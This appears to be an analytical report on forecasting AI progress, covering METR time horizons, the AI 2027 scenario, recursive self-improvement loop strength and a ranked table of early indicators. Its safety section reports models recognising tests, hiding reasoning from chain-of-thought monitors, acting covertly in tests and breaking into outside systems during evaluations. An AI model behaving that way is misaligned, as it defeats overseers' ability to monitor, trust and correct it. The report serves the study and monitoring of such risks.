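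Ge and colleagues conclude that forecasters must ask whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that they can answer this only with knowledge of the field. This conclusion holds even though their S-curve failed.

They presented their forecast cautiously, calling continued exponential growth plausible and saying they aimed to show how fragile existing forecasts of it were. They acknowledged that they tested each curve only on the data used to fit it, that their two-part model had more parameters than METR's line, and that the different ways of measuring error made the comparison unfair. They also had no direct evidence that base ability and reasoning multiply. Anyone who planned for a three-hour ceiling would have been badly wrong within weeks, though treating the paper as a possible alternative to the exponential would have done little harm.

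### The acceleration forecast

The best-known forecast of acceleration is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, and each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. The scenario projected that at the end of 2025, AI would complete tasks about four hours long 80% of the time.

By August 2025 this looked far too fast. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion tdo (2025) started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the four-hour figure with GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another checked SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the scenario's forecast was 85% by the end of August. The actual score was about 75%, so it had risen by roughly half as much as predicted.

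Then the gap in time narrowed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at about four hours in early 2026, so that milestone came only a few months late. The *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and judged that the quantities it had forecast had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule.

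When growth is accelerating, a forecast that is off by a few months can be wrong by a large factor about the level reached on a given date. Naam notes that the scenario's original trend line projected that AI would do tasks that take humans several months by late 2026. No AI system METR has measured comes close to that.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also taken very fast progress seriously. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled thinking there were reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning and training much larger models. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but without any very large jumps. Opus 4.6 reached eight hours about six months later.

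#### A possible second acceleration

The slope of the trend may have begun to change again in late 2025. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the finding that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

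Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That scenario therefore looks too fast when judged by time horizons, but too slow when judged by how much AI speeds up research.

The estimate of 1.9 is less firm than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

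A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, and Naam thinks this explains much of Anthropic's gain. Progress has sped up less among the leading models across all companies. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is 17% faster, but the two figures come from different versions of the index.

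Mowshowitz also describes another reading of the data on public models, in which the break was a single jump in capability, at Mythos, and progress otherwise continued at its old rate. He rejects this reading because Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly.

The largest recent miss by a trend forecast was on a narrower measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that this horizon would probably pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. If so, the forecast for 2030 came true about three years early. This is the best candidate for a level jump in these data, but it rests on one model that solved almost all the tasks,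 and the full estimate ranges from 8 minutes to an hour.

#### Benchmark tasks and real work

*AI 2027* also made a forecast about real research, where the evidence is more mixed. Naam estimates that AI agents at Google complete 80% of real tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes. He puts this 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after his own adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 to 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October 2026, because OpenAI's horizon lengthened much more slowly than the extrapolated ones.

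Progress has been faster on harder tasks. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months.

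Both results can be true if agents are learning to do difficult work sometimes but still fail at some easy work. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give the agents, and may have chosen differently as the agents improved. Even so, the gap between benchmark and workplace results shows that a forecast can be right about time horizons but wrong about how useful the systems are.

### Forecasting panels

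Panels of forecasters can combine trends with other knowledge, so they might have done better than trend extrapolation alone. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, held a large tournament in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. They forecast scores on three AI benchmarks and when an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

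Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and AI experts about 25%. For a gold medal by 2025, the probabilities were 2% and 9%.

Despite their strong general record, the superforecasters were further off than the experts on these four questions. Their caution about dramatic change, a good habit in many fields, made their forecasts less accurate here. However, four questions are a small sample, and the outcomes were not independent, because the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. The tournament also closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so its participants had less evidence than anyone who extrapolated METR's trend in 2025.

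### Where the measurements run out

METR's series cannot show what happened to the slope after the spring of 2026. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs enough tasks that are shorter than the horizon and enough that are longer. METR noted in its progress report for February 2026 that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, a few failures on long ones determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. The human times for those long tasks are mostly estimates, even in the enlarged suite.

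A reading of "at least 16 hours" fits several growth paths. The four-month rate implies 16 hours in April 2026, and the 89-day rate implies 35. A sudden jump to 100 hours would also have given this reading. The series rules out the three-hour ceiling and the old seven-month rate, but it cannot distinguish steady growth at the new rate from a further break.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. AI models kept improving quickly where a program could check their work, but when METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

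With a new task suite, METR can measure stronger models, but a change in the trend's slope becomes harder to interpret. When METR last enlarged the suite, the estimated doubling time got shorter even though the pace of AI had not changed. To separate the effect of new tasks from a real change in pace, METR has to run older models on the new tasks, and some of them are no longer available.

Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability* (2026). He argues that AI capability has no scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without one, nobody can say whether AI is accelerating or stalling. The plateau dispute is an example, since the same horizons seemed to grow steadily when plotted in logarithms and to level off when plotted in hours. But a forecast of a particular measurement can be tested without such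 a scale. METR's measurement of 12 hours disproved the forecast of a ceiling of about 200 minutes, regardless of how much general ability an extra hour represents.

Some forecasters have filled the gap by converting capability-index scores into time horizons. Naam describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models have time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion is based on models whose time horizons METR could still measure. If the relationship between index scores and time horizons has since changed, the estimate would be wrong, and nobody could detect the error using METR's original tasks.

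## Which AI measurements could show a regime change first

METR's time-horizon series could not show a further change of slope after the spring of 2026. Even a series that can still measure better models shows a break only after those models have been built and tested. A forecaster who wants earlier notice has to watch something that changes before the models do, such as how AI companies do research.

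Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes five tests for a regime shift in AI, including whether simple scaling models still predict performance, whether systems improve their own training without human oversight, and whether labour markets and law can adapt within years. These tests may help determine whether a break has happened, but most would detect one late. Scaling models stop predicting performance only after the break, and labour markets react even later.

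### Five criteria for an early indicator

A good early indicator measures something close to the cause of the break, so it changes first. If AI takes over AI research, the research changes before the models improve, and the models improve before other firms use them. The indicator also has to be measured often, because an annual figure can't reveal a change that is over in six months. It should have little noise, so that analysts can detect a change sooner without more false alarms. Its scale needs room to show further progress, which METR's tasks no longer had once models could finish nearly all of them. And it should be hard to distort, whether by a company that wants to look successful or by a change in what people count.

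Almost no measurement meets all five criteria. Economic growth is hard to distort and has no ceiling, but many steps separate it from AI research. An engineer's estimate of how much AI helps is directly about the cause, but it is easy to exaggerate.

### A warning from inside a network

An indicator that does well on most of these criteria comes from a very small neural network. *Grokking* is a sudden switch from memorising examples to solving the general problem, long after the network has learned its training examples perfectly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* by training a network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They showed it 30% of the possible sums. The network had memorised these after about 1,400 passes through them, but it failed on the unseen sums until about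 pass 9,400, when its performance on them improved sharply.

The researchers analyzed the trained network and found that it treated numbers as angles and added the angles with trigonometry. They then measured how much versions saved during training relied on this method, and found that the reliance had grown steadily since about pass 1,400. Someone tracking it would have had about 8,000 passes of notice, compared with almost none from the test scores.

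But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had already studied the network after the jump. Researchers have no completed example to study for a break that has never happened before.

Later work only partly extends the result to larger models. In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) found this sort of delayed learning in a published seven-billion-parameter language model, along with internal measures that tracked its later progress on tests. In the smaller Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues examined, the new attention patterns appeared at the same time as the new ability, so they explain the jump but give no advance warning of it. Nobody appears to have shown an internal warning of this kind in a leading commercial model. The companies that train those models hold the saved versions that such a study would need.

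### The strength of the feedback loop

Most people who forecast a sharp acceleration expect it to come from AI that improves AI. The quantity closest to that cause is the loop gain, k, since the process sustains itself once k reaches 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate it as a product:

k = (return to research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

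Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The researchers assume that it triples each year and that research effort (people and the chips they use for experiments) does too. These equal growth rates make the return to research 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. So k reaches 1 if one more ECI point makes research about 15% (1/6.5) more productive.

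Cunningham and colleagues test this on the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time had found no clear gain from AI on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which puts k at about 0.56, well below 1.

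Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make k smaller. The value of k also depends on people's share of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people account for a third of research effort, quadrupling their output multiplies the total by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain is then 3% per point, and k is about 0.19.

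Another possible error works in the opposite direction. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the researchers believe the gain per point has been rising. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% and the next eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the later points would have added about 15% each, which is right at the threshold. Plausible assumptions therefore put k between about 0.2 and 1. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

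#### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

Ramez Naam expects fast progress but no explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a k between 0.1 and 0.2, at the low end of the estimates. He points out that, without human help, OpenAI's models completed only 86% of the company's real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. A system that improved itself alone would have to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

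This is strong evidence that AI cannot yet do research on its own. It is weaker evidence about k, because a loop can be strong while people remain part of it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates autonomy from the strength of the loop, which in its model depends on how much of AI's contribution survives checking and ends up in the next AI model. A team that quickly checks and uses an AI system's ideas may pass on more of them than a fully automatic process whose results fail the tests.

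The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam's conclusion with a different argument. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at sums with four-digit numbers to solving a famous open problem within about three years. Which side is right depends largely on how much of AI research can be checked as easily as a proof.

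#### Why a strong loop may be hard to see

Burtsev also shows that k can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. When k is just above 1, improvements grow only slightly from one development cycle to the next. The length of the cycle also limits how fast they can build up, however much research a company does. A forecaster should therefore watch how long companies take to turn a better model into a better successor.

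Progress can also be fast while k is below 1, for example because a company buys more chips, so the slope of a capability score alone cannot show whether the loop is self-sustaining.

Measuring one company may not be enough either, because companies learn from one another. Suppose each of two companies has a gain of 0.6 from its own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would, because their combined gain is 1.1.

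A loop that passes 1 may soon fall back below it. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a spurt could look like the start of an explosion on the measures that respond first.

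Better data would narrow the range for k. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how much technical progress the agents produce. An experiment that gave randomly chosen researchers a more capable model would provide the most direct evidence. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

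### AI's share of AI research

Companies already publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider can repeat them.

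Other measures rose just as steeply. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the code each engineer adds per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less.

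A share of work is a poor guide to speed. If AI did a fraction s of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

At 26% the factor is 1.35, at 50% it is 2, at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Most of the effect comes at the end, so a share that rises smoothly could have a sudden effect on speed. (AI can also help with the tasks that people lead, which makes the real speed-up at low shares larger than the formula implies.)

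The last few per cent of research tasks may also be the hardest. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly and leave the high ones untouched. Its share of the harvest rises steeply at first, and a forecaster who extended that trend would expect it to pick every apple. Likewise, AI's share of research tasks may rise only because companies have handed over the easy ones.

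Outsiders can check progress in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, where people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's estimate that a further 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 on improving an already highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions. The same amount would have paid people for a speed-up of about 4%.

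The contest covers one narrow kind of research, and METR considers its cost estimate very uncertain. But anyone can rerun it with each new model, and it measures what agents achieve beyond the work people have already done. It is also much harder to distort than a company's rating of its own tasks.

### How much faster research is going

The actual speed-up of research is more useful to measure than AI's share of the work, because it reflects any remaining bottlenecks. The best estimate comes from METR's review of Anthropic. Infobae reports that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3). METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI, which would mean that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

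This surprised some close observers. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic published an estimate of at least 1.5 and raised it to 1.7 within weeks. METR then estimated 1.9 on Anthropic's index. That last increase reflects new data as well as any change in pace, because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

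Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Given the gap between 12 and 2, a forecaster who had only self-reports could be badly misled.

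A doubled pace could come from a loop that sustains itself or from one that doesn't. A loop with a k of 0.5 would eventually double the pace and then stop adding speed, while a loop with a k just above 1 could also have doubled the pace so far but would keep adding speed. A second doubling without faster growth in compute would be much harder to explain with a weak loop. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, though it was not confident in this conclusion.

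Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can check little of METR's evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were redacted because they could show other developers how to go faster. That is a real risk of openness, but redaction gives companies control of the most valuable early indicator, which is supposed to monitor them.

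Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Based on the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to the threshold.

### Algorithmic efficiency

If AI makes researchers more productive, they should develop better algorithms, and the compute needed for a given capability should fall faster. The rate of that fall reflects research productivity more directly than capability scores do, because it excludes progress that companies get by buying more chips.

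The estimates differ too much to reveal a moderate change, such as a doubling of the pace. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year for leading models, depending partly on which stages of training each estimate covers. Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers do the calculation. They first estimate how much capability extra compute adds, using families of models that a company trained with the same methods. They then convert the remaining progress into an equivalent amount of compute. The less capability extra compute seems to add, the more compute the same remaining progress converts into. The estimate was a fourfold gain a year using one family and a 20-fold gain using another. Before the conversion, the two results were much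 closer, at 0.26 and 0.40 capability units a year.

A forecaster should therefore track the yearly gain in capability at constant compute, without converting it. That gain is still uncertain, at 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. Measuring it also requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and public estimates have become unreliable for models released since 2024. Companies could fix this by publishing the compute figure for each model.

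Another weakness of the measure is that it depends on model size, because some new methods work well only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but 1.5 for small ones. If companies stopped building larger models, algorithmic progress might appear to slow even though researchers worked as productively as before.

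### Capability scores

Capability scores come later in the chain, but outsiders can produce them, new models arrive every few weeks, and Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks when models approach the maximum score on old ones. The ECI showed the 2024 change in slope, but only long after it happened.

In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detecting an acceleration took about four times as long when they raised the noise in the scores eightfold. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so an acceleration confined to one company would take longer to find. The rate of false alarms ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record, and the researchers recommend using their method only to pick out cases for closer study.

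Public scores also miss models that companies haven't released. If a company uses its best model for research for several months before releasing it, public scores lag behind the loop by that many months. Regular reports of benchmark scores for unreleased models would remove this delay without revealing how companies trained them.

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can check, and AI research could speed up progress on these tasks more than on others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, in which case a break in the ECI would be real, but forecasters would be wrong to infer an equal break in AI's usefulness.

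### Compute and revenue

Compute is an input to AI capability, so its growth could change before capability does. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, citing Epoch AI, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Outsiders can estimate this stock from chip sales and data centres, and a large building site is hard for a company to hide.

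Compute may be the best early indicator of a slowdown, because data centres take a long time to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. If cancellations spread, forecasters would learn of the compute shortfall well before the models that would have used that compute were due.

If AI research causes an acceleration, measurements of compute might not show it at all. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would have seen nothing unusual.

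Revenue is harder to distort than most figures from AI companies, because customers have to pay, but it can still mislead when customers switch companies. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. As Anthropic's share of the market rises, growth in the whole industry moves towards Anthropic's rate.

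Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and triples it each year, while a rival with the other 10% grows tenfold. Total revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. The industry seems to accelerate although neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd therefore wants to see whether Anthropic keeps growing tenfold a year once it has most of the market and can't take many more customers from others. Even then, faster growth might come from better products, lower prices or customers who had delayed buying.

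### Firms and the wider economy

Firms have to buy AI systems, reorganise work around them and trust the results before productivity changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than 0.5% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary upturn.

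Surveys also give a false alarm when firms try AI without relying on it. The share of firms that use AI somewhere can rise quickly while output stays the same. Reported productivity gains are therefore better evidence than adoption, but they take longer to appear.

Economic growth would be the last of these measurements to show a regime change. World Commerce Review describes a model in which AI leads to explosive growth, but output may take many decades to show it if the feedback is barely strong enough to cause it. Steady economic growth is therefore almost no evidence against a break in AI research. A large jump in growth would be convincing evidence of a change, but it would come far too late to prepare.

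### Safety indicators

The relationship between capability and good behaviour can change abruptly even while capability rises smoothly, as it would in a treacherous turn. None of the indicators above would reveal this, so safety needs to be measured separately.

Researchers can measure whether models recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises tests might behave well only in them. Good results would then no longer predict its behaviour elsewhere, and researchers couldn't detect this from the scores alone.

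Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) called this a valuable but fragile opportunity. Other work that year found that models often leave out what influenced their answers, and that training them to avoid suspicious reasoning can teach them to hide it. Models that can do more without writing out their reasoning leave less to read, and GPT-6 Astra's no-reasoning time horizon in 2026 suggests that the opportunity may be shrinking faster than forecasters expected.

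Unauthorised actions are the most direct evidence of trouble. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found that several companies' models sometimes acted covertly in tests. Extra training greatly reduced this behaviour, but it also made a model more likely to detect that it was being tested, which might explain part of the reduction. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations.

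Counts of such incidents are hard to interpret. If a company runs ten times as many agents with the same rate of misbehaviour, it will have ten times as many incidents. The count also rises when the company looks harder for incidents, and falls when agents get better at avoiding notice. Forecasters need the number of incidents per task, from tests that stay the same over time.

Tests can also miss rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would produce about 3,000 incidents over a million real tasks. Ruling out a rate of even 30 incidents per million tasks, at the same confidence, would take about 100,000 test runs with no misbehaviour. Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model may behave differently when tested, and more tests of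 the same kind would not correct the resulting error in a safety indicator.

### The candidates ranked

Indicators rank higher when they are close to the cause and someone can already measure them well enough to notice a change. Loop strength would rank first if companies published the data needed to measure it. Nobody has established thresholds for these indicators, so the readings are judgements about what would be hard to explain without a break. Safety indicators are ranked separately because they would reveal a different break.

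| Rank | Indicator | Reading that would count as a break | Likely false alarm | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed-up of research | The pace doubles again and holds for two generations of models, without faster growth in compute | The company is catching up with rivals, or the earlier period was unusually slow | Laboratories' own; outsiders have reviewed one company |
| 2 | AI's share of AI research | Agents complete research tasks of several days unaided, and progress speeds up with them | Companies hand over only the easy tasks | Laboratories' own only, apart from public contests |
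| 3 | Capability scores | The slope doubles for at least six months at several companies | New benchmarks, or gains only on easily checked tasks | Mostly outsiders' |
| 4 | Loop strength | Estimates of k exceed 1 for two generations of models in a row | Staff overestimate how much AI helps them | Outsiders' calculations from laboratories' own figures |
| 5 | Algorithmic efficiency | The yearly gain in capability at constant compute doubles | Wrong guesses about training compute | Outsiders' estimates |
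| 6 | Compute | The doubling time of the stock leaves the range of 4 to 12 months for a year | Delayed deliveries or a few very large orders | Outsiders' estimates |
| 7 | Revenue | Growth across the industry rises while market shares stay stable | Customers move to the fastest-growing company | Companies' accounts and press reports |
| 8 | Firm adoption | Most firms report clear gains in productivity | Firms try AI without relying on it | Independent surveys |
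| 9 | Economic growth | Growth stays far above its historical range for several years | An ordinary boom | National statistics |
| Safety 1 | Monitoring of written reasoning | Models do tasks of several hours without writing out any reasoning | The test tasks resemble the training data | Laboratories' and outsiders' |
| Safety 2 | Awareness of being tested | Behaviour differs clearly between tests a model recognises and those it doesn't | Models mention tests more often but behave the same | Laboratories' and outsiders' |
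| Safety 3 | Unauthorised actions | The rate per task rises sharply in tests that have not changed | More agents in use, or a more careful search for incidents | Laboratories' own for incidents inside companies; outsiders also run tests |
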